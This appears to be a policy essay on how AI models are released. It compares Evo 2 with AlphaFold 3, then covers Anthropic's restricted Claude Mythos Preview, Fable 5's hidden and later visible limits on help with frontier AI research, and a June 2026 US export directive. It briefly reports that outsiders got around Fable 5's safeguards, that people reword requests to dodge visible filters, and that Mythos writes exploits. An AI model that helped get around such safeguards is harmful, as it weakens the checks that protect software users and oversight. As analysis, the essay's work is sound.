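The security argument for restricting release is that nobody can recall a dangerous model after publishing it. Gavi's *AI‑designed viruses are a test of whether biosecurity can keep pace* makes this point about Evo 2, while noting that the bacteriophage study does not show that AI can design a pandemic virus. The concern is probably greater for Evo 2, which writes genomes, than for AlphaFold 3, which predicts the shapes of molecules. Yet Arc published Evo 2, while DeepMind restricted AlphaFold 3 despite judging its added risks to be small. Security alone therefore does not explain why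 Evo 2's release was so much more open.

Reproducibility and security conflicted less for Evo 2 than they might have, because Arc had already removed the most sensitive data and could publish the rest. A team that trained a similar model on human viruses to help develop vaccines would have to choose between letting others fully check its work and keeping the model from people who might misuse it.

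Trump, Groff-Vindman and Cummings (2026), in *The time window before biological AI spreads*, suggest temporarily delaying the release of risky biology models. During a delay, public-health agencies, independent auditors and companies that screen orders for synthetic DNA would use the model to improve their defences. The developer would name the ability that worried it, say what would end the delay, and report afterward what had changed. They warn that without such conditions, a delay could serve only to protect the developer's business.

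By this standard, withholding AlphaFold 3's code for six months was not a safety measure. DeepMind named no dangerous ability and gave a commercial reason. Arc was more open about the risk it saw and how it responded, but it chose the safeguard itself, and most of the safeguard tests it reported were its own.

### Incentives and other differences

Companies have reasons to restrict models and institutes have reasons to share them, but two releases can't show how much those reasons mattered. AlphaFold 3 is directly useful for designing drugs, so keeping it from competitors was worth money. Evo 2 was further from a product anyone could sell, and an institute with a valuable drug model might have shared less.

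Evo 2 also involved commercial interests. Nvidia helped build it and offers it through its own software for biologists. Since Evo 2 takes a lot of computing power to run, releasing it for free may help Nvidia sell chips.

Comparing models from DeepMind and Isomorphic gives better evidence about incentives, because the science and many of the people stayed the same.

| Date | Model | What outsiders could get |
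|---|---|---|
| 2021 | AlphaFold 2 | Code and weights |
| May 2024 | AlphaFold 3 | A limited server and pseudocode |
| November 2024 | AlphaFold 3 | Code, and weights for approved academics |
| February 2026 | IsoDDE | A technical report |

Each new model was more useful for designing drugs than the one before, and each was less open at release. This fits the commercial explanation that Kohli gave in 2024. The change may also be partly because DeepMind is a research laboratory, while IsoDDE belongs to a drug company. DeepMind opened AlphaFold 3 further after scientists protested and while others were building copies. Those scientists had influence because DeepMind wanted them to accept its paper as science, and Isomorphic did not need that acceptance for IsoDDE.

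## Claude Mythos Preview: a company chooses who may use its strongest model

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, its strongest model at the time, but did not release it to the public. It offered the model to selected organizations through Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing flaws in important software. Anthropic said in the model's system card that its policy on dangerous models did not require this restriction.

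### The reason for the restriction

Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model whose hacking ability came from its skill at writing code and working through long tasks alone. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the model had found thousands of serious zero-day flaws (flaws unknown to a program's developers), including some in every major operating system and web browser.

One flaw had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another had survived for 16 years in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. The model also combined several flaws in Linux to give an ordinary user full control of the machine. Developers had patched all of these before the announcement.

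Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other companies would have models as capable as Claude Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards. Restricting access could therefore only give defenders time to fix flaws before attackers found them. Anthropic planned to release models of this class to everyone once it could block their most dangerous outputs.

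This was a more specific reason than OpenAI had for delaying GPT-2. Zvi writes in *Claude Mythos* that OpenAI did not know what GPT-2 could do in 2019, whereas releasing Mythos Preview to the public would have given anyone with a credit card ways to attack nearly all software. Simon Willison, a developer who had no access to the model, found the security risks credible and called the restriction a reasonable trade-off.

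### Who got access

Anthropic named 11 launch partners, none of them a university. Ten are large companies: the technology firms Microsoft, Google, Apple, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, Cisco and Broadcom, the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, and the bank JPMorganChase. The other is the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access to the model, but Anthropic didn't name them in the announcement.

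Anthropic promised these organizations up to $100 million in credits to use the model. After that, they would pay $25 per million tokens (pieces of words) they sent to the model and $125 per million it generated. Anthropic also gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Partners at first had to keep their findings confidential, but Anthropic later let them share those findings with other security teams, regulators and the public, according to Tech Brew.

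On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. Anthropic estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This estimate was not a threshold for admission, so a hospital group or a small software maker could not have used it to work out whether it qualified, or to argue that Anthropic had wrongly left it out.

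The most prominent institutions without access were European. According to The Next Web, euro-area finance ministers, the European Central Bank and several governments demanded access after learning that the model had found flaws in systems that European banks used. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, became the first EU body to get access, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported on 1 June. NATO also got access, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

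The Brussels think tank CEPS (2026) complained that ENISA had spent weeks petitioning a private American company to let it see a threat to Europe's own infrastructure. CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic relations, blamed Europe instead, noting that putting such a model on the European market would have exposed Anthropic to strict scrutiny under the EU's AI Act. Anthropic may not have been entirely free to decide. *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* reported in May that the US government opposed wider access for security reasons.

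Academics had no regular way to get access to Mythos Preview. Anthropic runs a programme that gives outside researchers free use of its models, but the programme excludes unreleased models, which Anthropic reserves for a very small number of testing partnerships.

### Flaws found and flaws fixed

By 22 May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to the first progress report, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026). The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6.

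Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself and gave more detail about the results.

| Serious flaws in open-source projects, 22 May 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Checked so far, mostly by outside security firms | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as serious | 1,094 |
| Reported to the projects' maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

About 62% of the flaws the firms checked were as serious as the model had estimated, and another 28% were real but less serious. The 530 reports include some that Anthropic sent unchecked because maintainers asked for them.

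Maintainers had patched only 14% of the serious flaws that Anthropic had reported. Anthropic explained that many reports were recent, that some maintainers patch flaws without announcing it, and that others had more reports than they could handle. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down. Fixing a serious flaw took two weeks on average, but that average presumably leaves out the flaws that maintainers had not yet fixed.

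In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) called the programme "a fantastic PR move" and thought there was "something fishy about the data". He objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing the details.

Some secrecy was unavoidable, because details of unpatched flaws would help attackers. But in April Anthropic published cryptographic hashes for many of the flaws. A hash is a short code computed from a document. Once Anthropic releases the document, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the text has not changed since April. This can prove that Anthropic knew about a particular flaw by then, but not that other models would have missed it.

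### How big the leap was

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June. It treats finding a flaw as a separate skill from writing an exploit that uses the flaw for an attack.

Mythos Preview was a real leap in developing exploits. Epoch combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test this skill, into a single index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. Some sceptics thought the two models were about equal because they were looking at results for an early version of Mythos Preview or at tests that were too easy to separate them.

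The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. The number of serious flaws on public record at 21 notable organizations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing also paid for a lot of searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. The startup AISLE claims small open models recognized several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, though recognizing a known flaw may be easier than finding it in a large program.

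The developers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had already checked their code with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in the code and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding problems than the earlier tools.

Schneier went further and said it was "just not true" that Mythos Preview found flaws better than other models. The public evidence is inconclusive. Epoch thinks the model's main advantages in this work were fewer false alarms and better judgment of which flaws mattered. Mythos Preview can test a suspected flaw by writing an exploit for it, which saves people a lot of checking.

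Epoch's findings support withholding the model from attackers, because it would have given them a new ability to write exploits. The findings also suggest that defenders outside Glasswing lost less than the publicity implied, because they could already find many flaws with public models. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched Claude Security, a code-scanning product, customers used the public Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws.

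Other researchers can't fully check the exploit results. ExploitBench, an academic benchmark in Epoch's index, published the full records of its runs with other models but only summary scores for the version of Mythos Preview that Glasswing members used.

### Fable for the public, Mythos for approved users

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version for general use, on 9 June. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that less than three months earlier the company had considered no existing safeguards sufficient. As late as 2 June, Anthropic was saying that the safeguards it needed did not exist.

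Anthropic had described the problem as making safeguards both strong and precise, and Fable 5's were not very precise. Requests that touched on cybersecurity, biology or chemistry could go to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 instead, according to legost.in's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The public therefore got a stronger model for most work, but not for the work that had worried Anthropic. Glasswing members got Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards. The next section covers Fable 5's limits on AI research.

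In August Anthropic also began to offer Mythos 5 indirectly, through Claude Security. Businesses can have the model scan their own code. They get back a list of flaws and suggested patches, but they can't ask the model to write an exploit. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that the greatest risk comes from users who can steer a model themselves.

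Since 6 October, security teams have been able to apply for direct access to Mythos under the three tiers set out in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

| Tier | Main uses | Who can apply | User limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, studying malware, confirming flaws | Organizations and individuals | None by default |
| Red Team Access | Authorized test attacks, writing exploits | Organizations | 75 |
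| Specialized Access | Test attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organizations | 25 |

Glasswing members move to the top tier. The latest versions, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, are the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Mythos 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, about two thirds less than Mythos Preview.

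Academics can now qualify, six months after the first companies. Universities can apply as organizations. Individual researchers can apply for Defense Access with a paid subscription and a government photo ID, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days.

Red Team Access is harder for a university to get. Anthropic lists the evidence it wants from companies' own testing teams, security firms and government teams, but has no list for academic research groups. A university that applied as an organization with its own testing team would need proof of its security programme, such as an international security certificate or a paid bug bounty that had run for at least a year. A computer science professor who studies how AI writes exploits may have no influence over either. The uses Anthropic lists are all practical security work and don't include research on how Mythos behaves.

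Biologists waited longer for access. In late August Anthropic still limited researchers in biology and chemistry to its weaker Opus models, because Fable blocked professional questions about biology and drug development. By then the company had enrolled the first participants in a Mythos programme for life scientists, which it was setting up with the US government. Life scientists can now apply for Mythos 5.2 through that programme.

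### The case for company control

The best argument for letting a developer decide who may use its strongest model is that the developer knows the model best, can act quickly, can monitor users and cut off their access, and is accountable for the result.

Anthropic's staff began using an early version on 24 February, and their tests revealed the model's leap in hacking ability before any outsider could have measured it. The UK government's testers later found a clear step up too, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. But Anthropic's knowledge was incomplete. It acknowledges in the system card that staff discovered oversights late in testing that could have led them to underestimate the model. After Fable 5 came out, researchers at Amazon reported a way around its safeguards, according to ERP Today's *Anthropic’s Ban Lift and Claude Science Launch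 Test the New Rules*.

Outsiders also find it hard to check a company that knows more than they do. Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* quotes a sceptic who complained that Anthropic had announced a powerful model others couldn't evaluate. Epoch's review answered much of this complaint, but only two months later.

Anthropic also moved quickly, taking six weeks to go from first internal use to a working programme with more than 50 organizations. A legislature or a new agency would probably have needed much longer. But a less careful company could have published the same model just as quickly, and Anthropic's speed could not solve the shortage of people to fix flaws, which soon became the main obstacle.

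Anthropic's ability to monitor users and cut them off looked weaker in practice. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported on 21 April that a few members of a private online forum had been using the model since the day it was announced. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group had guessed the model's location from leaked information about the company's practices, according to Fortune (2026). They still had access two weeks after they first got in. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorized access through a supplier's systems, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

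If these reports are right, the intruders had access for two weeks because Anthropic either didn't notice them or didn't remove them. They reportedly weren't using the model for hacking, which may have made them harder to spot. This was a much smaller failure than the LLaMA leak, because the intruders never had the weights and Anthropic could end their access once it found them. Anthropic now requires multi-factor login and frequent replacement of the keys that give software access to the model. It also keeps users' data for 30 days by default to look for misuse.

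The claim about responsibility has less support. Anthropic promised in April to report publicly within 90 days and did so in 45, but outsiders had no obvious way to enforce the promise. A forum post, *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos*, argues that it missed another deadline. Anthropic's policy calls for a published discussion of risks when it releases a much more capable model. The discussion appeared on 7 April, after many partners had, by Anthropic's own account, been using the model for several weeks. If an attacker had used Mythos Preview against a hospital, the hospital and its patients would have suffered far more than Anthropic.

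### Objections to how Anthropic chose

Critics also objected to the choice of partners. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* describes Glasswing as limiting Mythos to "a few major technology companies". Starting with them made sense because one fix by Apple or Microsoft can protect a huge number of people who never applied for access. Open-source software also got some of the benefit through the Linux Foundation's membership in Glasswing and Anthropic's own scans.

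But some partners had a commercial stake. Participants could use the model through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so three of the 11 partners also sold access to it. Early use of the model may have helped CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks against competitors that didn't have it. This doesn't show that Anthropic chose them for business reasons, but published criteria would have let outsiders judge whether it did.

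RUSI asks who sets the tiers of access, on what published criteria, and what recourse people have if they are denied access. In April, Anthropic had published little about the criteria or recourse. Its current rules are much clearer about the criteria, at least for the lower tiers. In October, Anthropic also listed reasons for refusing an organization, such as a risk that a government could force the organization to hand over its access. Anthropic takes more care with applicants that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers.

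The rules are least clear for the top tier, which gives the most powerful access. Anthropic reviews each application for this tier together with the US government, and what it has published about the review mostly covers what applicants must submit. A refused applicant can try again after seven days, but Anthropic doesn't mention an appeal to anyone outside the company. It can withdraw access at its "sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

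### What the delay cost and what it brought in

The public waited 63 days between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of Fable 5. If a general release would have added a hypothetical $10 billion a year to Anthropic's revenue, the wait cost it about $1.7 billion, minus whatever Glasswing members paid. Anthropic probably lost few customers for good, since they had little reason to commit to a rival when Mythos Preview had the highest scores of any model on several coding tests. The $100 million in credits cost Anthropic less than that to provide, because it valued them at the price it charges customers.

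In return, Anthropic got worldwide publicity and close relationships with about 200 organizations, many of them potential large customers. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic expands Claude Mythos to 150 organizations across 15 countries* (2026) reports that the June expansion came a day after Anthropic revealed that it had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public. Investors had recently valued the company at nearly $1 trillion. If the restriction raised that value by 1%, it was worth almost $10 billion to the shareholders, several times the revenue lost in the example. A successful public launch might have raised the value too, so it is uncertain whether Anthropic gained overall from the restriction.

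An unrestricted release could also have done a lot of harm. Anthropic estimates that cybercrime costs the world perhaps $500 billion a year. If the release had raised that by 10% for 63 days, it would have added about $8.6 billion in damage. A company that bore a tenth of that damage would have lost $0.9 billion, less than the $1.7 billion it would have earned from the release.

With these numbers, a selfish company would have released Mythos Preview unless it expected to gain at least $0.8 billion from looking careful. The publicity that critics complained about may therefore have helped offset the cost of restricting the model. But a company can get such publicity by exaggerating a danger, and in April very few people outside Glasswing could check whether Anthropic had done so.

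## Claude Fable 5: a company limits outside AI research

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it deliberately made the model less useful for building frontier language models and did not plan to tell users when this happened. After a day of protest, it gave up the secrecy but kept the limit. Its own staff continued to use its best models for AI research.

### The limit in the system card

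Anthropic's launch post listed three areas in which Fable 5 would hand a request to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 and tell the user: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that the post left out a fourth area. That area was on page 13 of the 319-page system card, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*.

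Anthropic wrote that it would "limit Claude's effectiveness for requests targeting frontier LLM development", meaning work on leading large language models. Its examples were pipelines for pretraining (the first main stage of training), software that spreads training across many machines, and the design of AI chips. In *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, Willison (2026) quotes the passage, including the warning that these safeguards "will not be visible to the user".

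Fable 5 would still answer, but Anthropic named three ways it could weaken the answer. Anthropic could change the request before the model read it, use steering vectors to push the model's internal activity in a chosen direction, or retrain a small part of the model to be less helpful on these tasks.

Anthropic (2026) said the limit was for safety. It feared speeding up other developers who might build equally risky systems "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards", though it was unsure how severe this danger was. Its terms of service already banned using Claude to build competing models, but a technical limit would also stop people who ignored the terms.

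Anthropic estimated that the limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations. The effect on those organizations could have been large. If they accounted for all the affected traffic and used Claude as much as the average customer, the limit would have weakened the responses to at least 30% of their requests. AI developers probably use Claude much more than the average customer, and at ten times the average, the share would be at least 3%.

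### The protest and the reversal

Ready (2026) drew attention to the passage on the day of the release, in the post from which Willison took his title. Ready runs a small travel app and had trained some of its AI models himself. He wrote that if Fable 5 gave him bad advice about them, he would not know whether it had made a mistake, his problem had no solution, or Anthropic had quietly weakened the answer.

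The critics included open-source advocates who usually find Anthropic too closed and safety researchers who usually defend it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 curbs target China* (2026). Some users already distrusted the company. Earlier in the year, developers had complained that quiet changes to its programming tool, Claude Code, had made the tool worse (Goldman, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, 2026).

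Late on 10 June, Anthropic announced that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, as they did in the other areas. API customers would get a refusal with a reason. Anthropic apologized for making "the wrong tradeoff" and published a revised system card on 11 June.

Anthropic also explained why it had hidden the limit, in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*. According to the statement, when a limit is visible, people can reword a request until the notice disappears, so the developer has to restrict a wider range of requests. A wider limit takes time to build and catches more harmless requests. A hidden limit doesn't show people whether rewording has worked, so it can be narrower, and Anthropic could release the model sooner.

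This is a good technical reason, but it would apply at least as well to biological weapons, where Anthropic chose a visible limit. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* raises this question but does not answer it. Anthropic may have hidden only the newest limit because it had already spent a long time developing visible filters for other dangers.

Hiding the limit also had drawbacks that the 0.03% figure doesn't measure. Zvi argues that making users worry about sabotage in 3% of their requests is much worse than visibly downgrading 0.3% of them. Users couldn't have reported false alarms they couldn't see, so Anthropic would have lost the feedback it needed to correct them. Anthropic could also have widened the limit later without outsiders noticing.

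After the change, Fable 5 switched to Opus 4.8 while a LessWrong user was checking the mathematics in a published machine-learning paper. The switch was probably a false alarm, but Opus 4.8's work was good enough that the user would not have noticed it without being told.

### Lambert, Howard and Ball

Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the hidden limit "appalling". In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, he accepted that Anthropic was entitled to limit work on cybersecurity and biology, and considered it consistent to tell users when it did so. He objected that Anthropic had treated AI research differently, which made the limit look like a way to protect its lead, and asked why it had not used a visible filter. After Anthropic adopted one, he praised the quick change but wrote that it did not fully restore trust.

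A researcher who gets slightly worse training code may waste weeks on it before suspecting that anyone weakened it on purpose. Anthropic's defenders can reply that every AI company holds its models back in ways users don't see. Zvi gives the example of training models to avoid sexual and violent content. That limit is easier to notice, because a reader can usually tell when a story has no violence in it.

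Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the non-profit research group fast.ai, objected to the limit itself. He argued that Anthropic had chosen the opposite of the safe path, because the leading company would keep using its best model to advance AI while holding everyone else back. He proposed instead that the company with the top-ranked model agree not to use it for frontier AI work, while everyone else could (quoted in Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*). He thought the frontier could not advance under that arrangement.

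Howard's rule probably wouldn't stop the frontier from advancing. A rival could use the top model to build a better one, the rule would then apply to the rival instead, and the two companies could keep overtaking each other. A company could also avoid the rule by keeping its best model private so that it isn't ranked. Anthropic could add that it would be helping some developers who take fewer precautions than it does. But these objections don't address Howard's other point, that the limit increases the imbalance of power between Anthropic and everyone else.

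Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, worried about the effect on safety policy. He wrote that the "secret sabotage" gave new weight to the argument that AI safety had been "hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs". If he was right, people might also be less likely to believe other companies that say a model is too dangerous to release.

Anthropic's best reply is that it disclosed the limit itself and removed the secrecy within two days. According to Zvi, Ball later took a milder view. Although Ball still thought Anthropic should have known better, he credited it with quickly doing the right thing and considered its other safeguards crude but basically necessary.

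### A limit for others but not for Anthropic

Anthropic resolved only one of the critics' two complaints, the one about secrecy. The limit still applies to Fable 5 and its successors, 5.1 and 5.2, though flagged requests now go to the newer Opus 5, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*. In The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5*, Will Brown of the startup Prime Intellect says the message he took from the policy was "We don't trust anybody else to do AI research."

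Meanwhile, Anthropic said in its August risk report that AI had made its own research significantly faster, though probably not twice as fast, and that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code added to its products, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

Zvi noticed a tension in how Anthropic described this ability. In the June card, Anthropic judged that the model was not close to replacing its researchers and so fell below the company's threshold for dangerous automation of AI research, yet it considered the model helpful enough to keep from other developers. The two judgments are compatible, since the threshold is roughly a doubling of the pace of research and a smaller speedup could still matter in a close race. But they mean Anthropic applies a stricter standard to other people's use of the model than to its own.

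The limit probably slows Anthropic's closest competitors the least, because OpenAI and Google can use their own strong models for the same work. A university group or a small company that trains language models has fewer alternatives. Critics worried that academics would struggle to benchmark Fable 5 or to do AI research in the public interest, according to Understanding AI. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, complained that the limit would weaken the AI side of research on cancer and Alzheimer's disease.

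Anthropic says the limit is narrow and doesn't affect the vast majority of coding and machine-learning work. But the boundary is hard to draw, because some safety researchers train models from scratch to see whether different data makes them safer, and this needs much of the same software as building a commercial model. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* reports that several of these researchers said they couldn't tell whether the original limit covered their work and were reluctant to use Fable 5 at all. The visible version partly solves this, because they can now try a request and see whether the limit applies.

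### National security as a further reason

After the protest, Anthropic emphasized foreign rivals more. It told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the US and its allies led in advanced chips and the software that gets the most out of them, and that it did not want adversaries to use Claude to catch up. Silicon Canals reports that Anthropic described the targets as data pipelines for the largest language models and low-level software for certain non-standard chips.

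This explains why Anthropic limited a type of work instead of just banning particular customers. Anthropic has never officially sold Claude in China, but developers there have used it through resellers and false accounts. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to copy its abilities. A filter that examines the request works even when the customer's identity is false. According to The Next Web, Kyle Chan of Brookings thought Chinese developers might now find it "nearly impossible" to speed up work on their own models with Fable 5.

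But the filter also catches an American professor who works on an unusual chip. If foreign rivals were the main concern, Anthropic could exempt researchers at known institutions after verifying their identities, as it does for security researchers who want to use Mythos.

### Bans on competing use

Anthropic had restricted competitors long before Fable 5, mostly through its contracts. Its consumer terms forbid customers to use Claude to develop competing products or services, and *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* notes that they count training any AI model as an example. Read literally, the terms could bar a student from using Claude to train a model for homework. Anthropic told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such bans are standard in the industry, and OpenAI's terms also forbid using its models' output to develop competing models.

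Companies can also cut off a customer. In June 2025 Anthropic ended most of its direct supply of Claude to Windsurf, a coding startup that OpenAI was reportedly about to buy. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, told TechCrunch that it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI, and also mentioned a shortage of computing power. OpenAI's purchase fell through, and Windsurf regained access after another startup, Cognition, bought it in July. In August, Wired reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI for breaking its terms, but would still let OpenAI run benchmarks and safety tests.

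Few people thought Windsurf had become dangerous, and Anthropic did not say it had. Businesses often refuse to supply their competitors, and Zvi considers it legitimate for Anthropic to keep rivals from using Fable 5 to build their own models, even if its motive is partly commercial. But Anthropic presented a similar restriction on Fable 5 as a safety measure. This is a problem because people may accept a safety measure that they would resist as a business tactic, and regulators may be slower to question it.

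These limits also encourage customers to look for models that nobody can take away. *Open platforms beat power plays*, a letter in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, reported that the Fable 5 limits and US government action in the same two weeks were speeding up this search among businesses and countries. If the search succeeds, the limits will have helped create the less controlled competition that Anthropic says it fears.

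### The conflict of interest

The argument against company control here is that Anthropic wrote the rule, decides which requests break it, and gains if rivals work more slowly. Outsiders have to rely on its judgment that other developers would take too few precautions. Even a sincere company in this position is likely to overestimate the danger of helping competitors, because that mistake does it little harm.

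The restriction on Mythos Preview kept Anthropic from selling the model to the public, which cost it about $1.7 billion in the previous section's invented example. If revenue is proportional to traffic, the restriction on Fable 5 would cost only 0.03% of that example's $10 billion a year, or $3 million. Anthropic's willingness to accept such a small loss is almost no evidence of its motive.

Anthropic's fear could still be justified. As in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, keeping rivals further behind could make AI development safer, provided the leader uses the extra time for precautions.

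Customers could also threaten to switch to another company's model, and the protest changed Anthropic's policy faster than a regulator probably could have. But the critics knew about the hidden limit only because Anthropic had disclosed it. Customer pressure also works best on problems that many customers share. Far more people feared getting bad answers than wanted to train a frontier model, which may be why Anthropic stopped hiding the limit but did not remove it.

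### Telling a safety rule from a competitive one

An outsider can't read a company's motives, but safety and competition would lead to somewhat different rules.

| What to look at | Sign of a safety rule | Sign of a competitive rule | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exemptions | For developers with strong safeguards | For customers who don't compete | No known programme for AI development |
| Reason given for a refusal | A danger | The company's terms | Competing models |
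| Work covered | Only what speeds up the frontier | Any competing product | A narrow set of frontier tasks |
| The company's own use | Limited too | Unlimited | Extensive |
| Use of the lead | More time for precautions | Faster releases | Two new versions in five months |

Exemptions are the most useful sign, because a safety rule need not stop a careful developer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 describes verification programmes for life scientists and security teams, but none for AI developers. Anthropic says in its help pages that it plans to widen access for the same two fields. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), also from Anthropic, reports that a more precise biology filter cut fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests.

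Two innocent reasons might explain the lack of exemptions, though neither explains why a university researcher with no plans to build a frontier model could not apply for one. Demand may be low, since by September Anthropic counted the AI-development filter among those with the fewest false alarms. It is also harder to judge whether another company's precautions are adequate than to check that a biologist works at a hospital.

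Anthropic's stated reason for refusing requests about AI development also looks commercial. *Refusals and fallback*, its guide for API customers, explains that requests about cybersecurity and biology are refused because they could enable harm. For AI development, the reason given is that a request could help develop competing models, which Anthropic's commercial terms restrict. This is weaker evidence, since the guide is only a short technical summary, but a company that mainly feared careless developers could easily have given that reason instead.

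The narrow scope suggests that Anthropic did not want only to hurt competitors, since it could have enforced its whole ban and refused to help with any competing product. But doing so would have driven away many ordinary customers who train small models.

The last two signs are harder to interpret. A company that sincerely trusted its safeguards would still use its model for research. Anthropic's quick releases don't suggest that it is using its lead to be more cautious, but nobody outside the company knows how fast it would have released them if rivals had been closer. Anthropic could make this sign more informative by committing to test for longer whenever it is ahead by a stated margin.

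Because the limit is now visible, outsiders can also test it. They could ask Fable to help train a small coding model, which might compete with Anthropic's products but wouldn't advance the frontier, and then to help with a large training run meant only for safety research. If Fable often refused the first request, that would suggest competition plays a larger role in the limit than Anthropic admits. If it refused only the second, the filter would fit its stated purpose, but it would still be unclear why safety researchers can't get an exemption.

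Such a test needs many requests, and Anthropic charges for those it blocks in this category. It does this to discourage people from probing its filters at scale, a concern that also applies to biology. A free allowance for independent auditors would let them check the limit without making it cheap for everyone to find a way around it.

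## June 2026: the US government restricts two companies' releases

Three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government effectively forced it to withdraw both models. Two weeks later OpenAI, which had planned to offer GPT-5.6 to everyone, launched it to about 20 companies that the government had approved. Earlier in June, President Trump had signed an order that made government review of new models voluntary.

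### A voluntary review

Some officials had wanted more. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, suggested vetting new models "just like an FDA drug", according to an essay in Just Security, a journal on law and national security. In May Trump pulled a draft order hours before the signing ceremony over concerns that it could slow American companies in their race with China.

The president's 2 June order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several agencies 60 days to design a review. The director of the National Security Agency would use classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models were "covered frontier models". Developers could then let the government use a covered model for up to 30 days before they gave it to "other trusted partners". They could also choose those partners with the government.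 The government would then see the model before the first outside testers, and possibly long before the public.

The order ruled out using this review to create a mandatory licence. Axios (2026) reported that David Sacks, the White House's chief AI adviser, had secured that limit because he worried about "regulatory capture", in which the biggest companies shape the rules to suit themselves. J. Benton Heath argued in Just Security that the administration could not lawfully have required licences anyway without a basis in existing or new law, and the order named none. Ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department used an export law.

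### The directive of 12 June

At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. The letter required the company to get a licence before any foreign person, inside or outside the United States, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The rule also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Gizmodo, the company had less than 90 minutes to comply. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

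An administration official told Axios that another company had claimed it could get past the model's safeguards, and that officials had failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release. The official wanted the model locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had strengthened its own security. Lutnick's letter didn't mention any of this.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
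| 2 June | Trump signs the order on voluntary review |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | Commerce imposes the licence requirement, and Anthropic withdraws both models |
| 26 June | Commerce lets some US organizations use Mythos 5 again, and OpenAI launches GPT-5.6 to approved customers |
| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |
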